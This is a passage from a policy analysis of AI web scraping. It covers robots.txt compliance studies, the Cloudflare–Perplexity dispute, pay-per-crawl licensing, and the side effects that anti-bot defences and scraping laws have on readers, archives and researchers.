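In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how far scrapers still follow robots.txt by changing the file on a busy university website every two weeks. The original file disallowed only a few minor pages. The next version requested a 30-second delay between pages, another disallowed everything except one folder, and the last disallowed the whole site. Eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's, were exempt from the last two versions.

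The researchers then calculated how often each bot complied. For the full ban, they measured compliance as the share of the bot's requests that went to robots.txt, which bots may always read.

| Bot | 30-second gap | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
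| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user requests) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome (a browser with no visible window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |

A full ban appears to change more bots' behaviour than a request to leave 30 seconds between pages. Of the 27 bots for which Kim and colleagues report significance tests, 12 complied significantly better after the ban and six after the request for a gap. The big declared AI crawlers responded most clearly to the ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules, since average compliance fell from 62% for the gap to 26% for the ban. But many bots were already leaving 30 seconds between pages before the request, and a bot that visited only once counted as complying.

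Applebot's score may also be misleading. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a robots.txt file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot, and the university had exempted Googlebot. That would explain why Applebot obeyed a full ban in another study, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), in which Liu, Luo and colleagues set up two websites that refused AI crawlers and waited six months. Nine AI crawlers arrived uninvited and seven obeyed. Bytespider read the file and ignored it, and ChatGPT-User made one visit without reading it.

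Bots that act on a user's request were much less consistent in obeying robots.txt. Liu and colleagues asked apps in ChatGPT's store to open the forbidden pages, and identified 23 crawlers run by outside companies. Only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never read it. The robots.txt standard doesn't clearly cover a program that fetches one page because a person asked for it, so some of these developers may think the rules don't apply to them.

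Both studies score only bots that give a recognisable name, so neither can assess a scraper that poses as a person. The results fit the view that the norm worked because companies cared about their reputations. Large companies that identify themselves mostly still obey a full ban, whereas anonymous operators have no reputation to protect. Sites must also give crawlers time to notice a change, since fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers that Kim and colleagues watched checked robots.txt again within a week.

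### Who uses the file, and to refuse whom

A voluntary rule also depends on people being able to state their wishes. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of 38 who knew about it and had their own websites, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how.

The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt freely, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had used it. By contrast, 75% of the surveyed artists who were new to robots.txt said they would probably use it once they knew what it did.

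Companies that want to appear in chatbots' answers generally don't block AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of 569 start-ups' websites named no AI crawler in their robots.txt files on October 7, 2026. Only 18 sites refused a training crawler, and three refused an AI search crawler. They most often refused Bytespider (15 sites), Common Crawl's CCBot (13) and GPTBot (11). Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their method in advance. Reputable news sites are much stricter. In Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' 2025 data, more than half refused GPTBot, and 40% to 50% refused each of the other major AI crawlers.

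Start-ups' favourite target, Bytespider, is one of the crawlers least likely to take any notice.

### What exposure has changed

In the inequality V > C + pF, public exposure works like a fine. The penalty F is the loss of customers, staff or partners, and p is the chance that the public identifies the operator.

iFixit, a website of repair guides, got the result it wanted. In July 2024 its chief executive, Kyle Wiens, complained publicly that Anthropic's crawler had hit the site about a million times in a day. iFixit added a rule to its robots.txt file and the crawler stopped. Anthropic said that its crawler respected such rules. The complaint brought the problem to public attention, but the rule may have been enough without it.

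At about that time, many other sites were failing to keep Anthropic out because their rules used an old name for its crawler, according to a 404 Media report recounted in InsideHook's *AI Website Scrapers Are Evolving at Alarming Rates*. ClaudeBot's perfect scores in the later studies suggest that Anthropic does honour rules that use the current name.

A dispute began in August 2025 when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared user agents and rotating networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Cloudflare had tested this with newly created sites that no search engine had indexed, and Perplexity could still answer questions about them. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

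Perplexity replied that an assistant fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler, and that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's own. Such a mistake would make the problem smaller, but it wouldn't explain how Perplexity answered questions about the test sites. The argument about users is stronger. Masnick of Techdirt, for example, uses an AI tool to check drafts against news articles, and some of the sites block it. Pixel Envy's *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* agrees that people should be free to read public pages with any browser, but not that this freedom necessarily extends to machines.

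Public shaming works best when a company accepts that what its critics describe would be wrong. Perplexity was a known company, but exposing it did not produce agreement about the rule, and Reddit sued it over scraping two months later.

Public pressure has no effect on an operator nobody can name, such as the "shadowy actors" LWN was still blaming more than a year after Corbet first wrote about the problem.

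Some in the scraping industry want to write the missing rules themselves. Jo Levy chairs the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection, which defends open access to public data. Levy has urged scraper developers to join standards discussions, according to Politico's *How to stop AI from eating the open Internet* (2025). The reporter attended an event in San Francisco where programmers were demonstrating ways around scraping blockers.

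### Paying for pages

Payment could replace the visitors that websites used to get in return. Publishers and AI companies have tried three main arrangements.

In a direct deal, a publisher sells broad access to its archive for a lump sum. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) argues that this works well when both sides are large, because they negotiate once and know what they will get. Cloudflare counts more than 50 major agreements in the year to mid-2026, according to IT Brief. These deals have also affected robots.txt files. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their rules against GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, and many belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI.

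Cloudflare introduced pay-per-crawl for its customers in July 2025. A site's owner can let each AI crawler in free, block it or set a price. A crawler that has to pay receives the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which web engineers defined long ago but hardly used. Cloudflare collects the money, and prices can differ between sites and crawlers without negotiation.

Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed the Really Simple Licensing standard when it launched in September 2025. A site adds a link to its licence in robots.txt, and the licence can require a credit, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Like the rest of robots.txt, the link is a request that crawlers can ignore.

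Uptake is hard to judge because no public figure seems to exist for what websites have earned from Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl. Chowdhury reported in September 2026 that the service was still in private beta, 14 months after its launch, although Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) announces that a market for paid content has arrived. Marc McCollum of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent creators and supports Cloudflare's model, doubted in August 2025 that AI companies would agree to pay per crawl.

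Cloudflare has already begun to change the product. The new version, Pay Per Use, pays publishers when their work contributes to an answer. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* explains that it made the change because one page might be crawled once and cited in thousands of answers, while another is crawled repeatedly and never used. In one trial, the search company Ceramic.ai pays for content that appears in its results and reports the queries, citations and rankings. In another, AI agents using You.com buy individual premium pages as needed. PPC Land's *cloudflare stops charging ai per crawl and starts paying per answer* notes that neither company disclosed prices.

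Paying websites each time a chatbot uses their content addresses the loss of readers better than paying them for each crawl, but it requires more trust. Websites can count crawls in their own logs, but they have to rely on the AI company to report how often its chatbot uses their content.

### What a site can charge

An operator has no reason to pay more than a page is worth, or more than it would cost to take the page without paying. With L as the price of a licence, the operator buys only if

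L < V and L < C + pF

The hypothetical operator from the earlier examples values a page at 0.1 cents and can scrape it for 0.02 cents. If there is no risk of punishment, 0.02 cents is the most a site can charge for it. The table applies this to LWN's archive of about 750,000 items.

| Situation | Highest price per page | Price of the whole archive |
|---|---|---|
| No effective defence and no legal risk | 0.02 cents | $150 |
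| A defence that triples the cost of scraping | 0.06 cents | $450 |
| The same defence and an expected penalty of 0.05 cents a page | 0.1 cents | $750 |

In the last row, the page's value limits the price, so stronger defences or larger fines would not raise it. Payment depends on blocking and law because they determine how much of a page's value its owner can collect. A real company might pay somewhat more for reliable access or to avoid bad publicity.

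Chowdhury's own proposal, terms.txt, gives an example price of 0.2 cents for each page used in training. The invented operator would refuse to pay that. Under the proposal, a bot signs each request with its operator's key, as in Web Bot Auth, and declares its purpose. The site's server checks the signature and the price, then serves the page with a signed receipt. These checks took 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request in Chowdhury's tests. Unlike Pay Per Crawl, the system works on a site's own server, so a small site wouldn't need a CDN.

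Chowdhury acknowledges that the scheme can't force a scraper to sign a declaration or show what an operator does with a page afterwards. A company could declare that it wanted a page for search and then train a model on it. But the signed declaration would give a publisher evidence for a lawsuit, which anonymous requests don't.

A small fee per page might solve the problem of server load. At 0.02 cents each, the roughly two million pages a day that kernel.org serves to scrapers would bring in about $146,000 a year, more than enough for the processors and half of an administrator's time. But nobody can bill the scrapers, because they don't identify themselves, and an operator willing to identify itself could use the free bulk download instead.

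Google poses the opposite problem, since site owners can identify its crawler but can't block it without risking their place in search results. By Chowdhury's account, Google supplies about 88% of the visitors that search engines and other referrers send to websites, and its main crawler serves both search and AI products. Site owners can refuse some AI uses through a separate name in robots.txt, Google-Extended. The Next Web (2026) notes that Microsoft's and Apple's crawlers create the same dilemma. Publishers in this position can't bargain over the price of access because they can't refuse it.

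Cloudflare has more bargaining power than any one publisher. For websites joining on or after September 15, 2026, it planned to block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, and to treat a crawler with several purposes according to the most restricted of them. The policy puts pressure on Google to separate its crawlers, but it also lets one company set the default terms for a large share of new sites.

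Some owners can't sell access or don't want to. A platform that sells access to its users' posts may face copyright claims from those users and may have to comply with privacy laws on selling personal information, lawyers told Bloomberg Government. DeVault says he would refuse even a generous offer, because subscriptions fund SourceHut and its data belongs to its users.

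## What each approach costs readers, archives and researchers

Defences against scrapers, and the laws that back them up, also affect people who have nothing to do with AI. Technical measures mostly block or delay readers, while broad legal claims mostly threaten people who collect data openly, such as journalists and academics.

In *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, the programmer Willison (2024) quotes the writer Molly White's warning that any limit on bots will let some bots in and keep some people out. A site can only choose how strict to make its limit.

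### One blogger's rules

Chris Siebenmann, who works at the University of Toronto, writes a blog called Wandering Thoughts. In 2025, high-volume crawlers posing as browsers put a heavy load on it. Siebenmann began blocking them and wrote notices for anyone blocked by mistake.

In February, Siebenmann began turning away outdated browsers, mostly old versions of Chrome, because crawlers often identify themselves as these browsers (*You're using a suspiciously old browser*, 2025). In November, Siebenmann began limiting requests from cloud companies' networks, including Amazon's and Google's (*Your HTTP request is coming from a limited network area*, 2025). A third notice, *You're using a browser from a cloud provider network* (2025), is for visitors who use an ordinary browser from such a network.

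People rarely browse from a data centre, but some rent a cloud server and send their traffic through it for privacy. Siebenmann apologises to them and says they will probably stay blocked. Others with a fixed address in a server network can ask for an exception. They have to work out Siebenmann's email address from a hint, then send their IP address and, ideally, their browser's exact user agent.

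The rule about old browsers also affected people whose browsers were up to date. Feedly and Inoreader gather new posts from many blogs for their subscribers. Siebenmann lets both in when they identify themselves, but Feedly also visits while identifying itself as an old browser, and Inoreader may do the same. Subscribers then see the block notice instead of the blog, and Siebenmann can't correct this from the blog's side. People who use the Vivaldi browser, which can identify itself as Chrome, may need to change a setting.

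Siebenmann's blog blocks archive.today, a service that saves copies of web pages, because it behaves like a hostile scraper. It presents itself as old versions of Chrome and uses scattered IP addresses, some with false records linking them to Google. The Internet Archive identifies itself and can still copy the blog.

Siebenmann doesn't say how many bots or readers the rules stop, and the rules would miss a scraper that uses current browser names and home internet connections. But even an expert who explains each rule and answers email shuts out some real readers, and most blocked readers on other sites get less help.

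### Shared addresses and blocked countries

Websites that set a rate limit for each IP address assume that the address represents one visitor or household. But the older numbering system that much of the internet still uses has too few addresses, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed trained software to recognise shared addresses on Cloudflare's network. They found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited these addresses three times as often as others, even though a smaller average share of requests from them looked automated (7% compared with 13.1%).

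Suppose 1,000 people share an IP address, and a site allows each address 100 page requests a day. If 40 of them read three articles each in a day, the site refuses the last 20 of their 120 requests.

People in poorer countries are affected most, because North American and European organisations received most of the addresses decades ago and providers in Africa and much of Asia rely more on sharing. Giotsas and Fayed also report that Cloudflare's own bot detection is not biased against shared addresses, a finding that favours their employer. Still, an administrator who uses a simple limit without Cloudflare's data cannot easily tell which addresses thousands of people share.

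Cultural institutions told Weinberg that they had blocked all traffic from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. One institution blocked a school by mistake and couldn't make an exception, because its Cloudflare set-up did not let it approve individual addresses. It could only tell the school to contact Cloudflare. Its staff believed they heard about only a small fraction of such mistakes.

A site's own records don't show how many readers it has lost, because a blocked reader looks the same as a blocked bot. Another institution in Weinberg's survey counted a million visits in March 2025, and 125,000 after it removed suspected bots. If its filter had wrongly refused 1% of those 125,000 visits, 1,250 real visits would have failed that month, along with the 875,000 it was right to refuse.

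### Time, disability and old devices

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) estimated how much time people spend on Google's reCAPTCHA. The researchers added version 2 of the test to the forms that students at the University of California, Irvine used to create accounts and reset passwords, and the students didn't know about the study. Over 13 months they timed 9,141 solutions, from the moment the test appeared until Google accepted the answer. Solutions took 3.53 seconds on average. People who only had to tick the box averaged 1.85 seconds, and those who also had to pick out photographs averaged 10.4.

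They then assumed that people solve 100 million of these tests a day:

100 million × 3.53 seconds ≈ 98,000 hours a day

Over nine years, users spent an estimated 322 million hours on the second version of reCAPTCHA. The paper values this time at $2.4 billion, using a wage of $7.50 an hour. Its headline figure of 819 million hours also includes 497 million for the older test with distorted words, although its introduction attributes the whole total to the second version.

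The daily number of tests is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a 2010 reCAPTCHA help page, and the paper elsewhere describes the same figure as the number of daily users. The researchers kept it constant and called the result a lower bound. They are probably right that use has grown, and their students were probably faster than most people. But bots also solve these tests, as the paper stresses, which takes no human time, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of scale.

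The same paper's estimate that Google may have earned $888 billion from reCAPTCHA's tracking cookies is much less plausible. The estimate assumes that every test created a new cookie worth $2.70, but returning visitors often keep their old one. The paper puts worldwide spending on digital advertising in 2021 at $491 billion.

Someone who solved one CAPTCHA a day would lose about 21 minutes a year, but the burden is greater for people with disabilities. Blind visitors can't do the photograph puzzles, so reCAPTCHA offers a spoken version, but deafblind people can't use either. In 2017 researchers built a program that used Google's own speech recognition to solve 85% of the spoken tests, in an average of 5.4 seconds. A site that removes the spoken version to stop such programs also shuts out blind people.

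Proof of work takes longest on old devices. Zakaria estimates that a typical browser takes about two seconds on average to solve an Anubis puzzle at difficulty 5. A phone a quarter as fast would need eight seconds on average, and about one visit in twenty would take more than 24 seconds. Visitors who have switched JavaScript off can't get past the puzzle page. EFF warns that CAPTCHAs, proof of work and fingerprinting all have drawbacks for privacy and ease of use. Fingerprinting can also penalise people who protect their privacy, because a browser that hides details may look like a bot.

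### Archives and dependence on a few companies

Crawlers that give their real names are the easiest to block, and many archives and researchers run them. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes monthly copies of large parts of the web. Academics have used these copies to study subjects such as misinformation, and AI companies have used them for training. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick reports that many sites now block Common Crawl's crawler, and argues that these sites are destroying a public resource because AI companies might also benefit from it.

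Reddit told the Internet Archive that it would block the archive's crawler because AI companies were taking Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine. The concern was valid, since blocking a scraper achieves little if it can get the same posts elsewhere. But if a page changes or disappears during the block, the archive can't recover the version it missed, even after the block is lifted.

Logins and CAPTCHAs can also shut out the partners of cultural institutions. One institution told Weinberg that many of its partners use automated systems that can't handle either, and that serving those systems is a big part of its mission.

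Relying on a CDN moves many of these decisions to another company. Some of Weinberg's respondents had no independent way to check how well Cloudflare worked or whether its bot counts were accurate. They also worried that scrapers would work hard to beat a filter used by so many sites. If a large CDN misclassifies a reader's connection, that reader may have trouble with many unrelated sites at once, and none of the sites' owners can see why.

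Masnick expects companies that collect payments for publishers to gain more than the publishers do. He thinks Techdirt's roughly 80,000 articles are worth little to an AI developer. At the hypothetical operator's value of 0.1 cents a page, the entire archive would be worth $80.

EFF fears that signed bots will lead to lists of approved crawlers that exclude researchers, archivists and start-ups unable to pay. Signatures could also help unknown researchers, if sites use them to admit more bots rather than to refuse everyone who hasn't bought a licence.

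### Who a broad scraping law would reach

Suing a scraping company doesn't require readers to solve puzzles, but legal liability can give a site a reason to keep testing them even after bots have learned to pass the tests. Section 1201 protects only sites that use technical measures to control access, and Atkinson's version of trespass would require a serious attempt to keep bots out.

Broad legal claims also affect other people who use scrapers. Longpre notes in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* that the travel site Kayak uses crawlers to gather listings, and that security monitoring, accessibility tools and archives depend on them. EFF also lists journalists, shopping-comparison tools and researchers who investigate discrimination. Authors Alliance argues that if robots.txt or a site's terms became binding, private owners could override the public's right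 to use facts and to make fair use of copyrighted work.

In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Masnick argues that Reddit's theory of circumvention would break search engines and archives. His argument seems too strong for crawlers that identify themselves and stop when a site refuses them, because the legal claims that have survived so far concern bots disguised as people.

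The theory is riskier for investigators who have to disguise their bots. A researcher testing whether a housing site shows different listings to different customers has to look like those customers, because the site could treat a declared research bot differently. If that researcher got past a bot check 50,000 times, the minimum award under Section 1201 would be $10 million. The researcher might well win, but the defence could still cost as much as LWN's hypothetical $40,000 lawsuit.

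In the inequality V > C + pF, the chance of a penalty, p, is high for academics who publish their names and methods and close to zero for operators who hide behind residential proxies. A broad law could therefore deter academics more than the scrapers that overload websites. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that researchers have dropped for fear of being sued, so this harm is harder to document than the wrongful blocking of readers.

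Large companies can also afford licences and lawsuits that small ones can't. Solove and Hartzog (2025) add in *The Great Scrape* that a total ban on scraping would favour companies that already hold large collections of data. Amazon, Google and X have all announced or allowed for AI training on data they hold or can find publicly, while a new competitor would have no such collection to use.

### Replies to the open-web argument

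Several commenters on Masnick's article asked what website owners should do instead. Traffic costs money, and many small sites earn nothing. Masnick welcomes AI crawlers as long as they don't take Techdirt's servers down. EFF accepts that some sites may close rather than bear the cost, and neither readers nor archives could then visit them.

Masnick also worries that a right to block AI tools would extend to software that reads pages aloud to blind people. Traditional screen readers work inside the user's browser, so a website normally receives an ordinary request and there is no separate tool to block. The concern is more realistic for newer AI assistants that fetch the page themselves.

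Law professors Solove and Hartzog object to the idea that anyone may collect whatever is public. They argue that automation changes what a collector can do, whereas EFF has described scraping as "simply machine-automated web browsing". Clearview AI gathered more than three billion images to build a facial-recognition system that police forces use. Gathering them by hand would have been too expensive. The people in the photographs had no say, and they are rarely represented when a platform sues a scraper.

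Solove and Hartzog want websites to treat protection against scraping as part of their duty to keep personal data secure. On that view, Facebook owes its users some of the defences that inconvenience them. They also propose barring large-scale scraping of personal data unless the scraper first shows that it serves the public interest. The public benefit would have to outweigh the risks and at least match the scraper's gain. They suggest safe harbours for academics and journalists, and perhaps outright bans on some uses, such as scraping to identify people by their faces.

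The proposal would affect web archives much more than price-comparison sites, which collect few personal details. An archive inevitably collects a great many of them and would depend on an exemption. Solove and Hartzog admit that people will disagree about what the public interest requires. A small research group might find it harder than a company with a legal department to prove its case in advance.

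### Would narrower rules avoid the harm?

**Liability for overload alone.** A law could penalise only operators whose requests slow a site down or crash it. Most archives and researchers could comply by crawling slowly. At one request a second, a researcher could still copy LWN's 750,000 items in nine days.

Whether a bot overloads a server depends on the server as well as the bot. Weinberg notes that extra traffic is harmless to a server running at 20% of its capacity but can crash one that is near its limit, and that some collections crashed regularly before the bots came. One institution's system failed when AI scrapers and search engines' crawlers arrived together, and its staff couldn't decide which to blame. The law would therefore need a fixed limit on crawling speed or a warning from the site, so that crawler operators knew how much traffic was too much.

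Exemptions for research and archiving would protect the people EFF worries about, but AI companies could also use the exempt collections. Common Crawl's archives already serve both groups. An exemption would work better if it let archives collect pages but still applied the ordinary rules to commercial developers that copied them. Someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, which could exclude freelancers and hobbyists. The exemptions would not help commercial price-comparison sites.

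Placing duties only on commercial developers is probably the legal option that does least harm to archives and academics. The EU comes closest to this, because its opt-outs mostly restrict what developers do with pages and leave research institutions free to mine them. The cost of checking opt-outs falls hardest on small AI companies, which have fewer customers to spread it over. Legislators could exempt developers below a certain revenue, although a small company's crawler can overload a site as easily as a large one's.

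Sites can reduce the load from bots in simple ways that don't require identifying anyone. Willison (2025) runs two small public databases that bots were overloading. Adding servers got the databases working again, but Willison didn't want to keep paying to serve bots. According to the logs, the bots kept requesting new combinations of the filters that let visitors narrow down a table. Ten on/off filters produce 1,024 versions of one page. Willison switched the filters off, so the server could refuse those requests with little computation. Human visitors also lost the filters, but they didn't have to prove they were human.

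Caching and static pages, which EFF recommends, have even fewer side effects, though they don't suit every site. Sites can also offer bots their data in a separate, efficient format. Wikimedia has persuaded some companies to pay for this, but one of Weinberg's respondents rejected the idea because bots might still prefer the pages made for people. Scrapers at kernel.org ignore its free bulk download, which suggests that this worry is justified.

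The table compares the main options by their side effects.

| Approach | Who pays | Whom it harms by mistake | How reversible the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking networks, countries or old browsers | The site, in staff time | Readers on shared or cloud addresses, in blocked countries or with old devices | Easy to lift a block, but many blocked readers never complain |
| JavaScript tests, proof of work and CAPTCHAs | Readers, in time | Blind people, and people with slow devices or no JavaScript | The site can remove the test at once, but readers don't get their time back |
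| Filtering by a CDN | The site, in fees and lost control | Readers and small crawlers that the CDN misjudges, possibly on many sites | Hard for a site that has no other defence |
| Refusing archives' crawlers | Future readers and researchers | Archives that identify themselves | Permanent for pages that change or disappear in the meantime |
| Broad liability for scraping | Both sides, in legal fees | Journalists, researchers, archives and small competitors | Slow, because it takes a new law or a higher court's ruling |
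| Liability for overload alone | Operators who overload sites, and the sites that sue them | Careless researchers, and search engines that visit a weak server at a bad time | Slow to change the law, but operators can avoid liability by crawling slowly |
| Duties on commercial AI developers | Developers and regulators | Small developers | Slow, although legislators could exempt small companies from the start |
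| Caching and removing costly features | The site, in staff time | Readers who used those features | The site can restore them at once |
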